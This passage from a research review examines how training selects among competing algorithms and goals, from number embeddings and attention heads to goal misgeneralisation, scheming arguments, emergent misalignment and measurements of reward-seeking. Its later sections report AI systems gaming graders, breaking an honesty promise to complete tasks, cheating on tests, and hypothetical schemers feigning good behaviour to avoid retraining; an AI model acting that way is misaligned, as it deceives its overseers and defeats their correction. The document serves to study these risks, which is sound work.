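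The starting point therefore affects which algorithm training selects. In modular addition, the initial strength of each frequency predicted which frequencies survived. Here, a model's pretrained embeddings predict whether it learns to add accurately. This result is close to the prediction level, although the final training still used only addition. The experiment also changed everything in the embeddings at once, so it doesn't prove that the circles alone made the difference.

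In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Fourier features are a less reliable sign of an algorithm than they seemed. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every pretrained system they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. They therefore asked whether a simple classifier could predict a number's remainder from its embedding.

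A constructed example based on their proof shows why a peak isn't enough. Each number below 100 can be written as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and given the one-dimensional embedding r + Bm. If B is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.09, so they are easy to separate from the rest. If B is 1, the numbers 3, 12 and 21 all have the embedding 3. The average embeddings for the ten last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the peaks at period 10 and its harmonics are equally strong.

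The classifier scored 85 for last digits with a transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but only at chance with an LSTM's, even though the LSTM had a stronger peak. Both models had about 300 million weights and the same training text. To find out which part of the data mattered, Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. The transformer kept its peaks, but the classifier fell to chance. Exchanging numbers between texts, or allowing only one or two numbers in each training sequence, also weakened the result. The classifier can apparently read remainders because of how numbers occur with words and with one another in the training text.

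These experiments reach the prediction level for only one component. They make it possible to predict whether the embeddings will have usable circles, but not which addition algorithm will dominate. They also qualify the earlier result about training from scratch. Networks trained only on addition did learn circles when each number spanned several tokens, because each output token was a sum modulo 1,000. When each number was a single token, as in the 2024 experiments, whether the networks learned circles depended on the optimiser. Among pretrained models, usable circles appeared at every size from 124 million to 671 billion weights.

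### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not use modular addition on a circle of 12, which the question seems to call for because months repeat every 12.

They showed this by copying internal activity between prompts. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers when copied into an addition prompt, even though both lead to September and should look the same on a circle of 12.

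The addition takes place in layer 18, where 28 MLP units, about 0.2% of the units in that layer's MLP, work in groups, each handling a different period. For 6 + 8, one group computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4. Longer periods help to distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The model uses the same units for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. It represents months on a circle of 12, but at the position where the answer forms, researchers could reliably find that circle only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

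So the component found in the small networks also appears in the pretrained model, but the dominant algorithm isn't the one that a cyclic task seemed to require. The circles' periods come from decimal notation rather than the calendar. The account is still incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to change the model's answers reliably. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where part of the team works, also acknowledges this.

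Further training seems to strengthen the method a model already uses. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of questions with sums up to 96. Training it on these questions sharpened the base-ten circles it already had.

### Induction heads and function vectors

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in both small and large models. Later research found another candidate mechanism, the function-vector head. Given a prompt that lists "hot, cold" and "big, small", an induction head can find an earlier match for the current word and copy the word that followed it, while a function-vector head outputs a vector that represents the task, here "give the opposite". Adding such vectors to the model's activations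 can make it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They calculated each head's function-vector score by averaging its output over normal prompts for a task, inserting that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much this helped the model answer correctly. The top 2% of heads by this score barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads. But heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated, so removing strong induction heads could also remove heads that carry function vectors.

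They therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads hurt performance on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing the function-vector heads hurt it substantially. In the smallest model, the two removals had similar effects.

Part of the conflict with the 2022 paper arises because the two studies measured different things. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads do matter more in most of the larger models. Larger models therefore still use induction heads, but these heads don't dominate when the models learn a task from a few examples.

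Some induction heads may also turn into function-vector heads during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may combine copying with another mechanism, but that would not easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

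This resembles the image-classification network in which two strategies shared a layer and one helped the other form. Following heads through training can't show that the early stage is necessary, but researchers could test that by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Predicting hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state follows a Markov chain like those in the previous section, and an observer sees only a symbol that each state produces at random. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave sequences of these symbols to 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, without training them further. No single known algorithm matched the models' predictions across all 75 versions of the task.

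They examined the internal states mainly in Qwen-3-1.7B, under two conditions. In the first, each symbol almost reveals the hidden state, so the 2-Gen algorithm from the Markov chain experiments, which counts which symbol follows which, is nearly optimal. In the second, the symbols are noisy and the state changes slowly, so a good predictor has to combine many observations. A probe could read the 2-Gen prediction from the model's activity in both conditions, but patching that prediction changed the output only in the first. Patching had a strong effect in both conditions for a predictor that combines the last four symbols, using weights estimated from the sequence.

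Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use something like this short-window predictor, but they establish only that activity matching the predictor's output influences Qwen's answers. Good predictors often agree, so patching one predictor's output can also transfer information that belongs to another. When each symbol almost revealed the state, all the candidate predictors had strong effects. Probes can also find quantities that a model doesn't use. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the best possible estimate of the hidden state, but even replacing the whole internal state at that position failed to steer the answer as predicted.

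The study provides evidence at the component level and some evidence about dominance in one model. It also finds a variable that predicts which representation matters, but that variable is in the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed. In the small Markov networks, the number of training chains determined which algorithm the network learned. To test whether training data has a similar effect in language models, researchers would have to vary the pretraining data, as Fu and colleagues did for number embeddings, and see which predictor each model uses.

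## Learned goals: do the toy results predict them?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a network takes actions, a reward scores the results, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. Several goals can lead to the same actions, and so the same reward, in every training situation, but to different actions elsewhere. This is the same problem as the missing rows in a Boolean table, with goals in place of rules. "Goal" here means the outcome that an agent's actions reliably bring about, and it need not correspond to a separate part of the network.

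### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. In training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the team then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

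Counting collected coins can hide the problem, since an agent that runs right bumps into many of them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage may come from avoiding hazards better.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more randomness reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The original 100,000 levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to play well, but they couldn't separate the two goals because the coin never moved.

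An agent can also keep a goal that fits the training data imperfectly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the top right corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. The team suggests that keys were an easier target to learn because they gave more frequent feedback.

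Even the CoinRun agent doesn't have a single clear goal. It consists of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept running right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "reach the wall".

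### Counting the goals that fit

The CoinRun researchers knew which two goals to compare, but a more capable AI could learn any of an open-ended range of goals, and the most worrying ones would look perfect in training. A schemer, for example, is an AI that behaves well in training to gain influence it can later use for some other purpose. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined whether ordinary training would produce schemers, considering arguments from counting, simplicity and speed, among others.

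The counting argument starts from the fact that almost any long-term aim gives an AI a reason to score well in training. Whether an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible or prove theorems for ever, it needs to get through training first. An AI that behaves well for this kind of reason is called a schemer. Far fewer aims lead to good behaviour for the intended reason, so if every goal that fits is equally likely, training will almost certainly produce a schemer. Carlsmith also considers a looser version that is harder to dismiss. It assumes only that many kinds of schemer would score well and that nobody has a convincing reason why training would avoid them all. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys".

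In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In the earlier parity experiment, for example, training left out about a trillion possible strings, so 2 to the power of roughly a trillion rules fit the training data. Nearly all of those rules are useless on new strings, yet the transformers learned the right one. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability and produces contradictions when people divide up the possibilities differently. They also doubt that training selects among goals that exist apart from an AI's behaviour.

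One reply is that overfitting is rare now because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent it, and nobody has done the same for scheming. The parity experiment partly supports this, since the transformers overfitted when they had far fewer examples. Another reply is that the looser argument never assumed equal odds. But without that assumption it gives no probability, and the overfitting example still counts against it, because many bad solutions fit there too.

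Whether a count is meaningful depends on what is counted. We can work this out for the small OR/XOR network because it computes XOR only if its free weight w ends below −1.5.

| What we count | Share that is XOR |
|---|---|
| Rules that fit the training data | 50% |
| Values of w spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 42.5% |
| Values of w drawn from a standard normal distribution | 6.7% |
| Networks after long training with weight decay | 0% |

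All four counts are legitimate, but only the last describes what that training procedure produces. To apply a counting argument to goals, we would need to know how likely a large network's actual training is to produce each goal, and nobody knows that. So Belrose and Pope are right that a count of goals alone is no evidence of scheming. It doesn't follow that scheming is unlikely, because the training could still favour it.

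The goal that agents learned in CoinRun doesn't look like a random draw from the goals that fit, either. The agents that misgeneralised consistently learned to go right, across several random seeds, and a small change in the training data was enough to make agents pursue the coin instead.

### Simplicity and speed

The simplicity argument is one attempt to supply part of the measure. If training favours goals that take few parameters to represent, a general aim such as "get reward" has an advantage over a long list of rules for particular situations. The hierarchical grammar had the shorter description for a similar reason. A schemer's aim could be even simpler, since almost any aim can motivate scheming and training could settle on whichever is easiest to represent.

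However, a simple goal may need complicated machinery. A schemer has to work out that its aim depends on surviving training and that surviving training depends on reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this as unnecessary instrumental reasoning, which an AI that simply wants reward can skip. The intended goal might also be easy to represent if pretraining on human text has already made it prominent. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on whether simplicity means the length of the goal alone or the complexity of all the weights needed to act on it.

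Speed in this debate means the amount of computation needed to choose an action, whereas in the Markov chain experiments it meant how quickly a circuit forms. If training penalises unnecessary computation, a reward-seeker has an advantage over a schemer because it doesn't have to reason about long-term aims, and a set of habits may need less computation than either. The usual reply is that a schemer could also rely on habits and reason about its aims only when something unusual happens. But the circuitry for that reasoning might then be lost during training because it is never used.

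### Goals that cause their own selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) combine these considerations in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a motivation as a pattern that raises the probability of actions predicted to lead to some outcome. Training strengthens the pattern if those actions earn reward, so a motivation is "fit" to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select that motivation. To estimate fitness, they draw a causal graph from actions through reward to influence after deployment, and locate the motivation's target on it.

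Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. Some of the tests contain errors. The main candidates are:

| Motivation | Fitness in training | Expected behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Seek reward | Maximal, since reward causes selection | Probably continues to follow whatever is rewarded |
| Scheme for a long-term aim | Maximal if the aim requires influence after training | Seeks long-term power |
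| Follow a mixture of narrow drives | Maximal if the drives together cover every training situation | Depends on the drives |
| Do what the developer intended | Lower, since it forgoes reward from faulty tests | As intended |

We can't choose among the first three by fitness alone, so Mallen and Shlegeris add an implicit prior, which covers simplicity, speed, counting arguments and the habits a model brings from pretraining. They compare the result to Bayesian inference. They also warn against assuming that the fittest motivation wins, because current models often finish RL without having tried some tricks that would have earned more reward.

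In the behavioural selection model, fit competes with a prior, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for in-context learning. But the model has no numbers for either term, so it organises the arguments without predicting which motivations an AI will learn. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, also acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its motivations, which could change them.

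### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Language models give a more direct test of whether training favors a general solution. Researchers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. If the dataset contains only harmful medical advice, for example, the model could fit it by learning either to give bad medical advice or to behave badly in general. Models often learn the general behavior and misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

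Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training topic. They found that the general solution reached a lower loss for a given weight norm and was less sensitive to small disturbances. This resembles the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, although here the efficient solution is the harmful one.

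Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried another way to find the narrow solution. They varied the learning schedule, hoping to reach a different minimum, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Their failed search is weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning rarely finds the narrow solution. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The starting point therefore matters here, as it did for the frequencies in modular addition.

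The effect is harder to measure than accuracy on withheld sums. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports evidence that the measured amount of misalignment depends on which judge scores the answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also notes that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning changes very few weights, but describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

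*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial features of the data can change the result. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Training on narrow data did produce misalignment in these experiments too, so the disagreement is mostly about how stable the change is. The efficiency explanation would be less convincing if the models were partly responding to length.

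### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Much of the RL used on language models relies on an automated grader to score answers. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells these two kinds of model apart by changing what models believe about the grader.

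They took two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If R is the rate of the behaviour, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader favours it) − logit R(grader opposes it), where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)).

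A positive gap means that behaviour followed the grader. The test must set the grader's preferences against those of another authority. In an early version, the documents described only one authority's preferences, and models used them to infer what the other authorities wanted. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law requires a coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. When the documents gave the authorities opposed preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each of three test models had been trained to please.

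The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. In one task, the model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the work.

| Stage of RL | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | When the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the model believed the grader rewarded completion than when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise nearly as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late version's honesty seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to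 reward.

The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run across 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results cover coding tasks and a run without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in one setting but not another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and RL did not have the same effect. Olmo 3 differs from the model used in the earlier results in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

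### Diversity without the intended goal

In most of the toy cases, more varied training data favoured the strategy that works everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It similarly predicts that, with total compute fixed, more varied RL training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

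As a rough calculation, suppose each habit helps in only one kind of environment, reward-seeking helps in all of them, and training strengthens each in proportion to its initial strength and the number of episodes in which it helps. If 10,000 episodes are split evenly among 100 environments, each habit helps in 100 episodes and reward-seeking helps in all 10,000. Reward-seeking can then gain as much as each habit even if it starts at a hundredth of the habit's strength. If it starts at a two-hundredth, it needs 200 environments.

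*Physics of RL* studies a more detailed toy model and finds a similar trade-off. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, however unlikely it was at the start. The boundary is almost a straight line when diversity and the initial probability of reward-seeking are both plotted on logarithmic scales. But diversity favors anything that transfers between environments. One commenter points out that arithmetic also helps in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so diverse training should strengthen useful general skills as well.

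In CoinRun, diversity helped because the new levels made "go right" fail. Adding environments can't make reward-seeking fail in the same way. If a new environment has a grader and the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, reward-seeking earns full reward there too. Højmark and colleagues make this point about broadening the training data, which is the standard remedy. Where the grader is imperfect, the intended goal loses reward instead. The toy results therefore predict a general strategy, which in regression or grammar happened to be the one researchers wanted.

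The prediction still needs a direct test on language models, with the number of environments varied and everything else held fixed. The o3 results show a change during training, which could just as well have come from the length of the run or the model's growing ability as from the variety of environments.

### What toy tasks have that goals lack

For modular addition and Markov chains, researchers could list the competing algorithms and check that the network was doing little else, but there is no agreed list of the goals a model might learn. *What goals will AIs have?* includes distorted versions of the developers' written goals, the pursuit of reward, and useful proxies such as knowledge or power. Mallen and Shlegeris group possible motivations by how they lead to a model being selected. These categories overlap, and a model may have different motivations in different contexts. A score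 that places a network between two ideal predictors requires specifying both predictors. Even in CoinRun, researchers needed an extra experiment to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

A test that separates the rival goals is also harder to build, because a capable model may recognise it. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences into training documents partly for this reason. When the preferences were in the prompt, some models treated the conflict between the grader and users as a trap, and sided with users because they thought the evaluation would reward that. Their method can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, since both follow the grader while it is present. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest offering a model a credible, high reward for harmful behaviour. An AI that wants only reward would accept.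 One with the intended goal would refuse, but so would one that wants influence in deployment, because accepting could lead developers to retrain it.

In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent rather than one following a fixed set of reactions. They compared the probability of the path under every possible target square with its probability under simple rules for reacting to nearby squares. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent heading for the wrong square and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and then got lost. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

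Complexity is the least developed of the three. Researchers can compress a short program for ridge regression, but they have no comparable program for "do what the developer intends". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a possible starting point by extending the local learning coefficient to RL. Its theory predicts that training moves from simple policies that miss much of the available reward to complex policies that miss less. In a gridworld, the coefficient rose in steps as the missed reward fell. The coefficient measures the complexity of a whole policy in its network, so researchers don't have to describe the goal in isolation. However, nobody has used it to compare an intended goal with reward-seeking in a language model.

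## What width, depth and parameter count change

Most of the networks in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than the language models people use. The results are harder to apply to large models because size can change which algorithm training selects, and not always in the same direction.

Size can affect the choice in three ways. It can make an algorithm representable, for instance by supplying enough layers for the steps it needs. It can change how fast the rivals develop, so that a different one is ready first. It can also lower the cost of complexity, so that a better fit wins over a simpler solution more often. Several earlier cases can be sorted this way:

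| Case | What grew | Effect | How size probably acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata | Depth | Fitted harder automata | Representation, perhaps with easier training |
| Markov chains | Decoder and task vector | Stored more chains | Representation |
| In-context regression | MLP width | Memorised more | Cost of complexity |
| Reproducing one digit | Depth | Went from copying to a constant output | Speed or cost |
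| Clock and Pizza | Width | Kept the Pizza at higher attention rates | Unclear |
| Question formation | Depth | Favoured the hierarchical rule at intermediate depths | Unclear |

A limit on what the network can represent doesn't explain the single-digit result, because the twenty-layer network learned to copy images when it was trained on 60,000 digits. None of these cases isolates the effect of how quickly each circuit is learned, because the researchers who studied how circuits compete during training changed the data or the gradients, not the size of the network.

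### When memorising speeds up more than generalising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how model size affects learning speed. They trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 on half of the division table modulo a prime. They also trained networks of the same sizes on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the two learning times. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Larger ones memorised first and then grokked.

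Let P be the number of weights and f the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the training labels would fill. The fitted times were

memorising time ∝ e^(15.5f) and generalising time ∝ 1/P^1.11.

Doubling P halves f. If f falls from 0.4 to 0.2, memorising becomes about 22 times faster, but generalising becomes only 2.2 times faster. Once f is below about 0.1, doubling P again speeds up generalising more than memorising.

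Ranking ten primes by the network size at which the two measured times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent grokking began, with a correlation of 0.99. Grokking began in networks about a third smaller than the crossing size. The fitted curves imply that no network size should grok consistently for primes above about 168. None did at 193, 197 or 199, but some did at 173, 181 and 191. The two times aren't fully independent, because a network learning division may be memorising as well. Song and Ye also tested depth, but could make only two usable comparisons.

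### Width and data together

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the width and training set size of one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. Wider networks could memorise more random labels but also needed fewer examples to generalise. A network of width 64 got nearly all unseen sums right after training on 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

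With only 2,600 training examples, the effect of width on generalisation changed direction. The narrowest networks couldn't store the whole training set and partly generalised. Networks with widths from 24 to 40 memorised it all and got no unseen sums right, and wider ones began to generalise again. A researcher could therefore conclude that width favours memorising or that it favours generalising, depending on which widths they tried. With 4,000 examples or more, accuracy rose steadily with width.

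Huang and colleagues also mixed in subtraction problems with random labels. The networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they learned the rule for addition. The team suggests that language models may acquire some general abilities only at large sizes for the same reason, since they also have to memorise many facts. But the networks in the experiment grew in depth and width together, and the team inferred the circuits from accuracy on unseen sums instead of examining the circuits themselves.

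### Wider networks that sort with one layer

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, checked the mechanism at each size. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, a task that one attention layer can handle. When they removed the second attention layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly, and others got almost no lists right.

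With numbers up to 256, every network with an embedding width of 32 needed the second layer, and no network of width 80 did. The two outcomes were equally common at a width of about 61, so networks of that width could represent both solutions. Networks used the second layer more often when the range of numbers was larger. Nearly all used one layer when the numbers went up to 64, and most used both when they went up to 512. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a wide embedding can keep neighbouring numbers distinct with smaller weights, which training reaches more easily when the weights start small.

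The one-layer solution failed on longer lists, where more of the numbers are close together, while the two-layer solution handled them almost perfectly. Width therefore favoured the solution that generalised worse. In the related task of finding the smallest number, the one-layer solutions did better on longer lists, so neither kind of solution always generalises better.

Adding depth had a different effect from adding width. None of 50 four-layer networks with equal starting scales relied on the first attention layer alone. The layers' starting scales also mattered. In two-layer networks with numbers up to 128, 26% used both attention layers when the layers started at the same scale. Starting the second layer 30% larger raised this share to 100%, and starting the first layer 20% larger reduced it to zero.

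### Why "wider" is not one intervention

A parameterisation is a rule for how a network's starting weights and learning rate should change as the network gets wider. For example, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, gave the weights of a layer with d inputs a standard deviation of 1/d^γ. Under this rule, a layer with four times as many inputs starts with weights half as large at γ = 0.5 and a quarter as large at γ = 1. The starting scale strongly influenced whether transformers learned to combine simple operations or memorised the combinations.

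A network with one hidden layer of n units shows how much the rule matters. Let its output be

output = s · Σ vᵢ ReLU(uᵢx),

where s is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose that x is 1, the weights start with a typical size of 1, and the error is also about 1. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each active uᵢ by roughly ηs. All these changes push the output in the direction that reduces the error, so they add up:

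change in each unit ≈ ηs, and change in the output ≈ n · s · ηs = ηns².

Two choices of s and η keep the change in the output at about 1 for every width:

| Scaling | s | η | Change per unit, n = 100 | Change per unit, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 1/√n | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Maximal-update | 1/n | n | 1 | 1 |

Under the neural tangent scaling, a very wide network can fit its data while its units hardly change, which is called lazy training. The maximal-update scaling (µP) keeps the units learning features at any width.

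Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended µP to deeper networks. They proved that, within a broad family of scalings, every stable scaling that lets the output change during training becomes either lazy or feature-learning, but not both, as the width goes to infinity. The usual default becomes lazy because its largest stable learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. The theorem assumes a fixed number of training steps. Real networks with default settings do learn features because their width is finite.

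Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, found that this choice can change a conclusion about width. When they trained image networks on several tasks in sequence, wider networks forgot less of the earlier tasks under the neural tangent scaling but not under µP. An earlier study had found that longer training removed the benefit of width, which Graldi and colleagues attribute to the network leaving the lazy regime. They measured forgetting, not which algorithm the networks learned, but the choice of scaling can also change conclusions about algorithms. In grokking, for example, lazier training lengthens the delay before the network generalizes, so the same increase in width could lengthen that delay under one scaling and not the other.

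Transformers have more settings to adjust. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) lists four differences between the standard scaling and µP: the learning rates of the embeddings and of the normalisation layers, the initial size of the last layer, and the scaling of attention. *Spectral Reach* (2026) repeats a width sweep of image transformers under µP to separate the effect of width from that of feature-learning strength. Song and Ye varied only width and the prime in their main sweep, so their wider networks may also have differed in how lazily they trained.

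### What extra layers add

Depth has the clearest theoretical effect on what a network can represent. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search, which explores linked nodes by following links to a dead end and then backing up. The transformer takes the list of links as input and outputs each node it visits. They proved that for N nodes, one layer needs a size on the order of N², while a size on the order of N log N is enough for two layers. Size here means the number of attention heads times the embedding width times the bits of precision, not the number of weights.

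A transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can also check before each move whether the target is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 33 for eight. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient descent can learn the basic search, but their proof covers only a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, trained on relabelled copies of one graph. They did not show that a deeper network would learn the look-ahead through training.

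Adding layers to a language model normally adds weights too. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* by narrowing the MLP blocks as they added layers, keeping the total at 41, 134 or 374 million weights. They pretrained every model on the same amount of text, then fine-tuned it on tasks that recombine familiar words and structures.

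Deeper models generalised better, even among models with the same language-modelling loss or the same fine-tuning loss. Most of the gain came from adding the first few layers, and on one of the main tasks it levelled off at four to six layers. Depth helped with familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after it had appeared only as a subject. But even deep models of the largest size systematically failed on new sentence structures. If these models could represent a general rule for those structures, depth alone wasn't enough for training to produce it.

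Depth and width can have opposite effects. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, over a range of sizes, extra width reduced performance on a compositional task while extra depth improved it. A sweep that changes both can't separate these effects. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), the "depth sweep" from three to six layers also doubles the embedding width and the number of heads, so the layers contain about eight times as many weights. Scaling depth also requires its own rule for setting initial weights and learning rates to keep feature learning stable, as *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) shows.

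### Context against memory in language models

What a language model learned in training can also conflict with what its prompt implies. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested which one a model follows by reversing the labels in a prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and negative reviews positive. The researchers still scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant a model was following the prompt.

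Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels, while some large ones followed them. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Google's three sizes of PaLM give the cleanest comparison because they had the same training data, and their lowest accuracy with reversed labels was 31%. Size alone wasn't enough, since accuracy stayed at or above chance for GPT-3, even at 175 billion weights, and for versions of PaLM that Google had further trained to follow instructions.

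Later results are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also concludes that small models can't reverse their labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, every model tested, including models with little more than a billion weights, learned reversed labels on one group of tasks. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement, since *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to reverse labels than to adopt a persona. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) theorizes that the large models' behavior reflects a weakness, because they use more of the features in the input and are therefore more sensitive to noisy labels.

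When the prompt contradicts a fact, such as the capital of a country, size tends to have the opposite effect. Across 31 models, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that larger ones generally favoured the memorised answer. The wording of the question alone could change the probability of that answer by up to 95 percentage points, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the prompt. In all of these tests the weights are fixed, so the results show which of the abilities learned in training a model uses.

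### Is any direction general?

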